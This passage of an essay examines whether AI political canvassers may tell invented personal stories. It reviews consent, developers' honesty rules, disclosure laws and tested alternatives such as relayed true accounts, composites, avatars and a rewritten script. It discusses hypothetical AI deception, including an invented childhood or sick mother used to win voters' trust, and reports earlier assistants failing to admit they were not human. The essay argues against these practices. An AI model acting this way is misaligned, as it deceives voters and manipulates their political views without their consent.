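The clearest argument that a user can agree to such a life comes from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely. Someone who has expressly agreed to hear untruths about a subject has given up that right on that subject, so telling them such untruths isn't lying. A player who asks an AI to play a ship's captain has agreed to hear about voyages that never took place.

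Grotius went further and allowed tacit consent, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a helpful falsehood. Critics find definitions like his too lax. Tacit consent could excuse almost any well-meant deception. For example, a campaign could reason that voters benefit from becoming less prejudiced, so they would surely not mind a story about an invented refugee.

Express consent is much safer. The AI might say, "I can speak as Elena, a character our writers invented. Would you like that?" A voter who agrees will not be deceived by stories about Elena's childhood. A general notice that the chat uses AI would not be enough, because it leaves out the fact that the stories are invented. The campaign also can't consent on the voter's behalf.

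Even when a voter in a canvass has expressly agreed to hear a fictional story, any facts the argument relies on have to be true. A game's story serves its purpose within the game, but a canvasser asks the voter to apply Elena's story to real people and policies. If Elena says a hospital turned her away because she had no papers, the voter may conclude that real hospitals do this, and agreeing to a fictional Elena doesn't include agreeing to be misled about hospitals.

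### What developers' rules require

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, describes the values that Anthropic currently intends its Claude models to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in their training. It holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than many people hold themselves to. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a disappointing gift, and should "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it talks to. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

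Under these rules, Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implications. Among the seven sentences, that would exclude the shared "we" and the composite as well as the invented mother. Claude may appeal to emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could use Rosa's account.

The rules also make an exception for what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which both speakers know are not direct statements of Claude's own views. For example, Claude can write a persuasive essay or play a role when a user asks. In a canvass, however, the two speakers are Claude and the voter. The campaign knows that the childhood is invented but the voter may not, so the exception doesn't apply.

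A campaign that builds a product on Claude can give Claude another name and personality. It can't instruct Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. An invented hometown might look like part of a personality, but a sick mother invented to win a voter's trust is harder to defend. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening, and few voters would consent to having their trust won this way.

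Honesty is one obstacle to canvassing with Claude, but there are others. By default, Anthropic wants Claude not to share its personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, and to be wary of promoting its own views, because nudging so many people in one direction could affect society as a whole. The honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, so if a campaign asked it to write a false hardship story for a human volunteer to recite, Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm would apply instead.

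OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty and transparency value requires a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts.

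An invented childhood conflicts with this because it is a false account of what the model has done, as "People have told me" is of how it knows something. For role-play, the general structure matters most. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A user could presumably ask for a fictional character, but a developer would have less freedom to impose one on a voter who believes the character is real.

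The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version of the spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the revision probably changes little for a campaign. He criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models and readers without guidance on difficult cases. A persona whose invented past supports a sincere political argument is one of those cases.

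Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do. They don't guarantee that a model will never invent a past, and a campaign that uses another developer's model may have no such rules to rely on.

### What disclosure laws cover

Laws on AI disclosure deal mainly with whether people know they are talking to a machine. A 2018 California law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence an election. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems that talk directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

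Earlier systems often failed to meet even this basic duty. In January 2021, Gros and colleagues put 100 versions of "are you a robot?" to two voice assistants far simpler than today's LLMs. Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it was not human 15 times, and Google Assistant 35 times. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that a correct first answer is not enough, because people may follow it with "But you sound so real" and need another truthful reply.

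An AI that says it is a machine and then describes its mother has told the truth about the only thing these rules cover. A court might decide that the story about the mother undermines the disclosure, particularly if the disclosure came many messages earlier. Abercrombie and colleagues note that existing laws against deceptive trade practices may also apply to chatbots, but those laws concern business and might not cover a political campaign. The AI Act also bans some deceptive techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be difficult to show for one invented story in a ten-minute chat. California's law applies only to sales and elections, so it may not cover a canvass that aims only to reduce prejudice, with no vote approaching.

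## Honest substitutes and how far they have been tested

Because the law does so little to restrict invented stories, a campaign that wants an honest AI has to choose its own substitutes. The AI could relay a real person's account, combine several accounts, or speak through a synthetic face. It could also ask for the voter's story without telling one, describe a case it says is imagined, or pass the voter to a human who has lived through the events. Researchers have tested some of these options much more thoroughly than others, and few of the tests measured prejudice.

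### A real person's account

To relay true accounts, a campaign has to collect them and record whose each one is and on what terms they gave it. The AI then draws on this collection during the conversation. This approach keeps perspective-getting, the best-supported part of narrative exchange.

Research on deported US veterans adds to the evidence that the person in the story doesn't have to be present. In *Narratives about Deported Migrants who Served in the U.S. Military Reduce Animosity*, Moore-Berg, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) first ran a "tournament" with 2,050 people to compare how well three media messages reduced hostility towards immigrants. The most effective was a video about undocumented immigrants who had served in the US military and whom the government later deported. It reduced hostility and support for anti-immigrant policies, especially among Republicans. Luck helps decide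 which entry wins a tournament, so winners tend to look better than they are, but the researchers found the same effects when they repeated the test with 3,000 partisan voters.

These people watched a video, so the result is more direct evidence for an AI that plays a recording than for one that paraphrases it in text. A story may also need to come with facts. In an earlier study, *Empathy, Dehumanization, and Misperceptions*, Moore-Berg, Hameiri and Bruneau found that a media message increased empathy for migrants only if it also corrected misinformation about them. An AI could share a story and correct misinformation in the same conversation.

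The choice of whose story to tell can cause harm even when every word is true. In *Don't Single Out Military Deportations, Dismantle the Deportation Machine*, published by In These Times, a scholar of the military's immigrant workforce argues that saying veterans don't deserve deportation implies that other immigrants do. Moore-Berg and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since hostility fell towards immigrants in general. But a voter could feel warmer towards all immigrants and still want only veterans to be spared deportation.

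The details included in a story also affect whether it is honest. Moore-Berg and colleagues describe the veterans in the video as undocumented. According to Irwin and De La Cruz, in *Deportation of Military Veterans*, deported veterans generally came to the United States as children, had legal permanent residence, and have a criminal record. Mother Jones' *Mass Deportations Ensnare Immigrant Service Members and Veterans* describes Sae Joon Park, a veteran at risk of deportation who arrived from Seoul at seven and received a Purple Heart after being shot twice in Panama. He later developed post-traumatic stress disorder and a crack addiction, and went to prison after an arrest for drug possession. An AI that left out the prison sentence would make Park more sympathetic but hide why he was at risk.

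An LLM can introduce errors like this by accident. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common safeguard, in which the model searches a fixed set of documents and bases its reply on what it finds. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) explains that this limits invention but doesn't prevent it, because the model has learned from far more text than the documents contain and can override them. A model that could repeat only what the documents state explicitly would also converse poorly, since people constantly draw inferences when they talk.

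A safer design stores short versions of the stories, approved by their tellers, and has ordinary software insert them word for word. The LLM then writes only the sentences around them. Offer-Westort and colleagues' chatbot sent fixed messages of this kind. The software also needs a rule for when no story in the collection fits. Otherwise the model may invent a plausible person or make a vague claim like those in the caregiver study.

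Someone who tells their story to a friendly interviewer hasn't necessarily agreed to let an AI repeat it to thousands of hostile strangers. The campaign has to explain that use, show the teller the shortened version, and stop using the story if they change their mind. It also has to check that the story is still current. ACLU of Southern California's *Fighting for What Was Promised* (2026) describes advocates' success in bringing deported veterans back to the United States, so an AI could easily describe a veteran as exiled after they have returned home.

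### Composite stories

A composite story can protect the people whose experiences it uses and cover more than one life contains. It keeps a weaker form of perspective-getting, because listeners hear about real events that did not happen to the person they are picturing.

The fullest test was in a US school district of about 50,000 students that was redrawing its school zones for the first time in a generation. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* describes the researchers' two tools. StoryBuilder turned residents' feedback into stories, and StorySharer was the website where people read them.

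The researchers started with 2,480 personal stories and experiences from surveys and recorded meetings. LLMs separated events from opinions in each one and helped sort them into 190 themes. For each theme, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined three to five people's accounts into one story with a single first-person narrator, and added citations to the original words. Human reviewers then dropped 66 stories, edited 44 and left 80 unchanged, which gave 124 for the website. The processing cost about $250.

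The stories read well, but the citations were unreliable. Annotators checked 20 stories and judged nearly all of them readable and believable, but found the citations correct in only 55 percent of their judgments. Suppose that they passed a story only if every citation was right, and that errors were independent. With an average of about 4.5 citations per story, the accuracy of each citation would be

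0.55^(1 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 0.88

On those assumptions, a story with a single source would be right 88 percent of the time. Combining sources makes an error more likely.

The website had 1,675 visits of at least three seconds in four months, and readers used a citation in only 12 percent of them. Of 21 community members the researchers interviewed, 17 found the material authentic, though eight had doubts, usually about the stories rather than the original quotations. One objected that "we've just created an avatar parent" and suggested a list of direct quotes instead.

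The researchers also ran an experiment with 198 American parents. Each read four items about school diversity, in one of four versions: stories made mostly of experiences, stories made mostly of opinions, a mixture, or lightly edited quotes from residents. On a five-point scale, respect for the views expressed averaged 3.72 for the experience stories and 3.29 for the opinion stories, and trust averaged 3.64 and 3.26. In one analysis, the experience-based composites also earned more respect and trust than the real quotes. That suggests an AI earns less of both by quoting people directly, although survey answers are rarely well-told stories. The parents gave these ratings before learning that an AI had written the composites.

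None of the versions changed parents' views on school diversity more than the others. This is weak evidence that composites don't persuade, because the experiment was small. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Researchers would need about 2,500 participants per group to reliably detect the *d* of 0.08 that human canvassers achieved on immigration. With about 50 parents per group, the researchers could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.57 or more.

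### A true story adapted to the listener

An AI can also start with one person's true story and change the details to match the reader's life. *Perfectly to a Tee* (Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 people aged 18 to 25, about half of them paid online workers and half students. Each participant chose a common negative thought, such as feeling they had achieved less than others, and described their own situation. They then read a story about someone who had coped with the same thought. Some got a story based on a young adult's real experience and edited by psychologists and other researchers. The others got a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to fit their description, with the same coping strategies.

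The table shows average results. All ratings use a seven-point scale, and an asterisk marks differences that the researchers count as statistically significant on one-tailed tests.

| Measure | Workers, original story | Workers, adapted story | Students, original story | Students, adapted story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 5.03 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| Could relate to it | 5.16 | 5.75* | 4.48 | 5.05* |
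| Encouraged reflection | 4.71 | 5.31* | 3.96 | 4.55* |
| Fall in belief in the negative thought | 0.26 | 0.64* | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Words written about their own experience | 31 | 44* | 25 | 34* |

Adaptation made the stories easier to relate to (*d* of roughly 0.4 among workers and 0.35 among students), with no detectable loss of authenticity. It also led people to write more about themselves, which is the response canvassers hope for when they share a story. But the trial was about coping with one's own problems, and a story that helps readers feel less alone might not reduce their prejudice against other people.

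It also wasn't an honest use of the stories. The researchers had GPT-4 introduce each one with "Here's someone's experience that might resonate with you", although nobody had lived the adapted version. One student found it "reassuring to know that other people struggle with it too". The original writer had struggled with the same general problem, but hadn't lived the details that made the story feel familiar. Other readers became suspicious because a stranger's life matched theirs too closely. An honest AI could say that it had changed a real story to resemble the reader's situation, but the trial didn't include that wording.

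### A synthetic face

Video avatars can supply the face and voice that a text-based AI lacks. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two that the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research built as a demonstration. "Amina" represents a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Abdalla" represents a commander in the paramilitary force that many refugees have fled. A commercial service, HeyGen, animates the faces, and an LLM writes the replies using a separate document collection for each character. Amina's includes dozens of surveys and reports, along with folklore, religious texts and social media posts.

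Albrecht intended Amina mainly to help aid workers understand what refugees need, but he also suggested using her answers to make a quick case to donors, which would be a form of persuasion. He tested her on 20 questions from four surveys of refugees that were not in her collection, and her answers matched the real ones on 16. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent.

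Even a perfect score would not make Amina's life story true, because the surveys describe what is common among refugees and she speaks as one particular woman. She told a reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* that she had fled her hometown in June 2023 and was trying to keep her children safe. Many women could truthfully say this, but Amina has no hometown or children. Her story is a well-researched but invented experience by the tests of honesty in the previous section, unless her audience understands that she is a character.

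When the centre showed the avatars at a workshop in May 2025, the main objection was that nobody needed them. Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks, a lecturer at Columbia University, objected to "having one voice stand in for millions", according to SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025). *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) quotes other, unnamed participants who feared that the avatars might "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

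Albrecht argues that the alternative is sometimes no information at all, for example during fighting or an epidemic. He also recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur be able to approve or change Amina. His defence is much weaker for a political campaign, which has time to find real people and ask them. An avatar might still be useful for someone who wants to tell their own story but could face deportation if recognised. It could speak that person's exact words, with a label explaining that a real person's words are being spoken by an artificial face. A written account under a changed name would offer similar protection with less risk of confusion.

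### Asking without telling

An AI that asks for the voter's story without telling any avoids most of these problems. Fleischer considers asking the more important half of narrative exchange, but the field experiments provide almost no evidence that it works alone.

*Probing a Community-Based Conversational Storytelling Agent to Document Digital Stories of Housing* (Halperin, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) studied a chatbot that only collects stories. The researchers worked with the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a collective that records tenants' accounts of losing their homes. They interviewed 17 people who had told such stories, collected them, or both, and asked the tellers to try a prototype. Some thought talking to it could be therapeutic and that it might record stories nobody would otherwise hear. They also worried about bias and the loss of human contact. Some tenants had joined the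 collective after volunteers interviewed them, and a chatbot is less likely to build that kind of relationship.

The study was about documenting stories, so it doesn't show whether telling one changes the teller's views. Halperin and colleagues also cite research in which collecting stories retraumatised tenants or exposed them to retaliation by landlords. Canvassing by chat carries a similar risk. If Ned had talked to an AI in Michigan, the log would have recorded that his father was undocumented. A campaign that asks such questions should therefore delete identifying details quickly.

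The StorySharer interviews suggest a reason to relay a story before asking for one. When asked for their first reactions to a story, 12 of the 21 residents immediately began telling one of their own, while only three went straight to opinions. The narrator was a composite and had risked nothing, so a story may prompt another simply by showing what kind of answer is welcome. However, the residents were talking to a human interviewer, and many already had strong feelings about the school zones.

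### An openly imagined case

An AI can ask the voter to picture someone in a particular situation and say plainly that the person isn't real. This is closer to perspective-taking than perspective-getting, because the voter has to supply the thoughts and feelings. The best evidence for it comes from Bashardoust and colleagues' roleplay, which raised concern for refugees but didn't detectably change perceptions of them.

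An AI can honestly change an imagined case to fit the listener, which it can't do with a true account. If the voter is a nurse, the AI can make the immigrant a nurse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the case easier to relate to, and a close match would cause less suspicion if the AI had already said it made the person up.

An imagined case can still be unrepresentative, and the voter may later remember the person as real. The AI can do little about this beyond repeating that the person is imagined, and repeating it could weaken the story's effect.

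### A human who has lived it

The AI could also leave the story to someone who has been through the events. It would introduce the subject, ask for the voter's views, and offer a call with that person. The voter would then hear a first-hand story and could ask questions about it, which isn't possible with a recording. Kalla and Broockman's telephone experiment suggests that such a call can work, with a *d* of 0.08 among people who talked. But its canvassers called voters themselves, so it doesn't show how many people would accept a call offered by an AI.

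That number largely determines what the offer is worth:

gain = share who accept × (effect of the human − effect of the AI)

If one voter in ten accepts, and the human shifts attitudes by 0.12 and the AI by 0.06, the average gain across all voters is only 0.006. Those who accept may also be the least prejudiced to begin with. The storytellers would have to repeat a painful experience to strangers, some of them hostile. A campaign could offer a recording first and keep live calls for voters who still have questions.

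### The immigration conversation, rewritten

Most of these substitutes fit into the human script. The version below uses Irwin and De La Cruz's account of Alex Murillo, a Navy veteran. Murillo was a legal permanent resident, so his story would be misleading in a conversation about undocumented immigrants, the subject of the 2018 canvass. This version is instead about a policy relevant to his case, letting immigration judges consider military service before they order a deportation. The later lines assume the voter has described a boss who kept her on after she was arrested for drunk driving.

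| Step | What the AI could say | How it differs from the human script |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I'm an AI working for a campaign that wants immigration judges to be able to consider military service. Campaign staff can read this chat, and we delete it after 30 days. You can skip any question." | The AI discloses what it is, who it works for and what happens to the answers. |
| First rating | "From 0 to 10, how much do you support that idea?" | None |
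| Reasons | "What makes that the right number for you?" | None, except that the AI doesn't claim to share the voter's feelings. |
| People the voter knows | "Do you know anyone who came here from another country as a child? What has it been like for them? Please leave out names." | The request to leave out names protects relatives. |
| Relayed story | "I have no story of my own, but Alex Murillo has told his publicly. His parents brought him here when he was about one, and he grew up in Phoenix and joined the Navy. In 2008 a federal court convicted him of possessing marijuana. After he served his sentence, the government deported him to Mexico, and he left four children behind. He said he was 'good enough to fight and die for America' but not to live there. Would you like to hear him tell it?" | A human would describe themselves or someone they know. The AI names a stranger and offers his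 recording. |
| How common it is | "Estimates of how many veterans this has happened to range from hundreds to thousands over several decades, so it's a small share of all deportations." | Human canvassers seldom add this. |
| The voter's story | "Was there a time when someone showed you compassion when you really needed it? What did they do?" | The AI doesn't offer a hardship of its own. |
| Connection | "You said your boss kept you on because he knew your whole record. Should a judge be able to look at Murillo's whole record?" | None |
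| Objections | "He did break the law. The campaign wants judges to weigh that against his service, not ignore it." | None |
| Second rating | "Where are you on the scale now? It's fine if the number hasn't changed." | None |
| Handover | "If you have questions for a veteran who has been through this, I can arrange a call." | The human canvasser is already there. |

The campaign would have to ask Murillo before using these lines. Making his account public in recordings from 2017 and 2019 didn't amount to agreeing to appear in an AI canvass, and his circumstances may have changed since. The conviction has to stay in, even though it will make some voters less sympathetic to him, because it led to his deportation and is the first thing an opponent would mention.

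The largest cut is in the exchange about compassion, where a human canvasser would describe a hardship of their own. The cut may not weaken the canvass much, since the People's Action Institute's canvass had large and lasting effects even when canvassers left that exchange out. But a voter who has just described her arrest may well ask, "Has anything like that ever happened to you?" The model's instructions should include a true answer, such as "No, I'm an AI, so I've never needed a second chance from a boss. What did it mean to you that he gave you one?"
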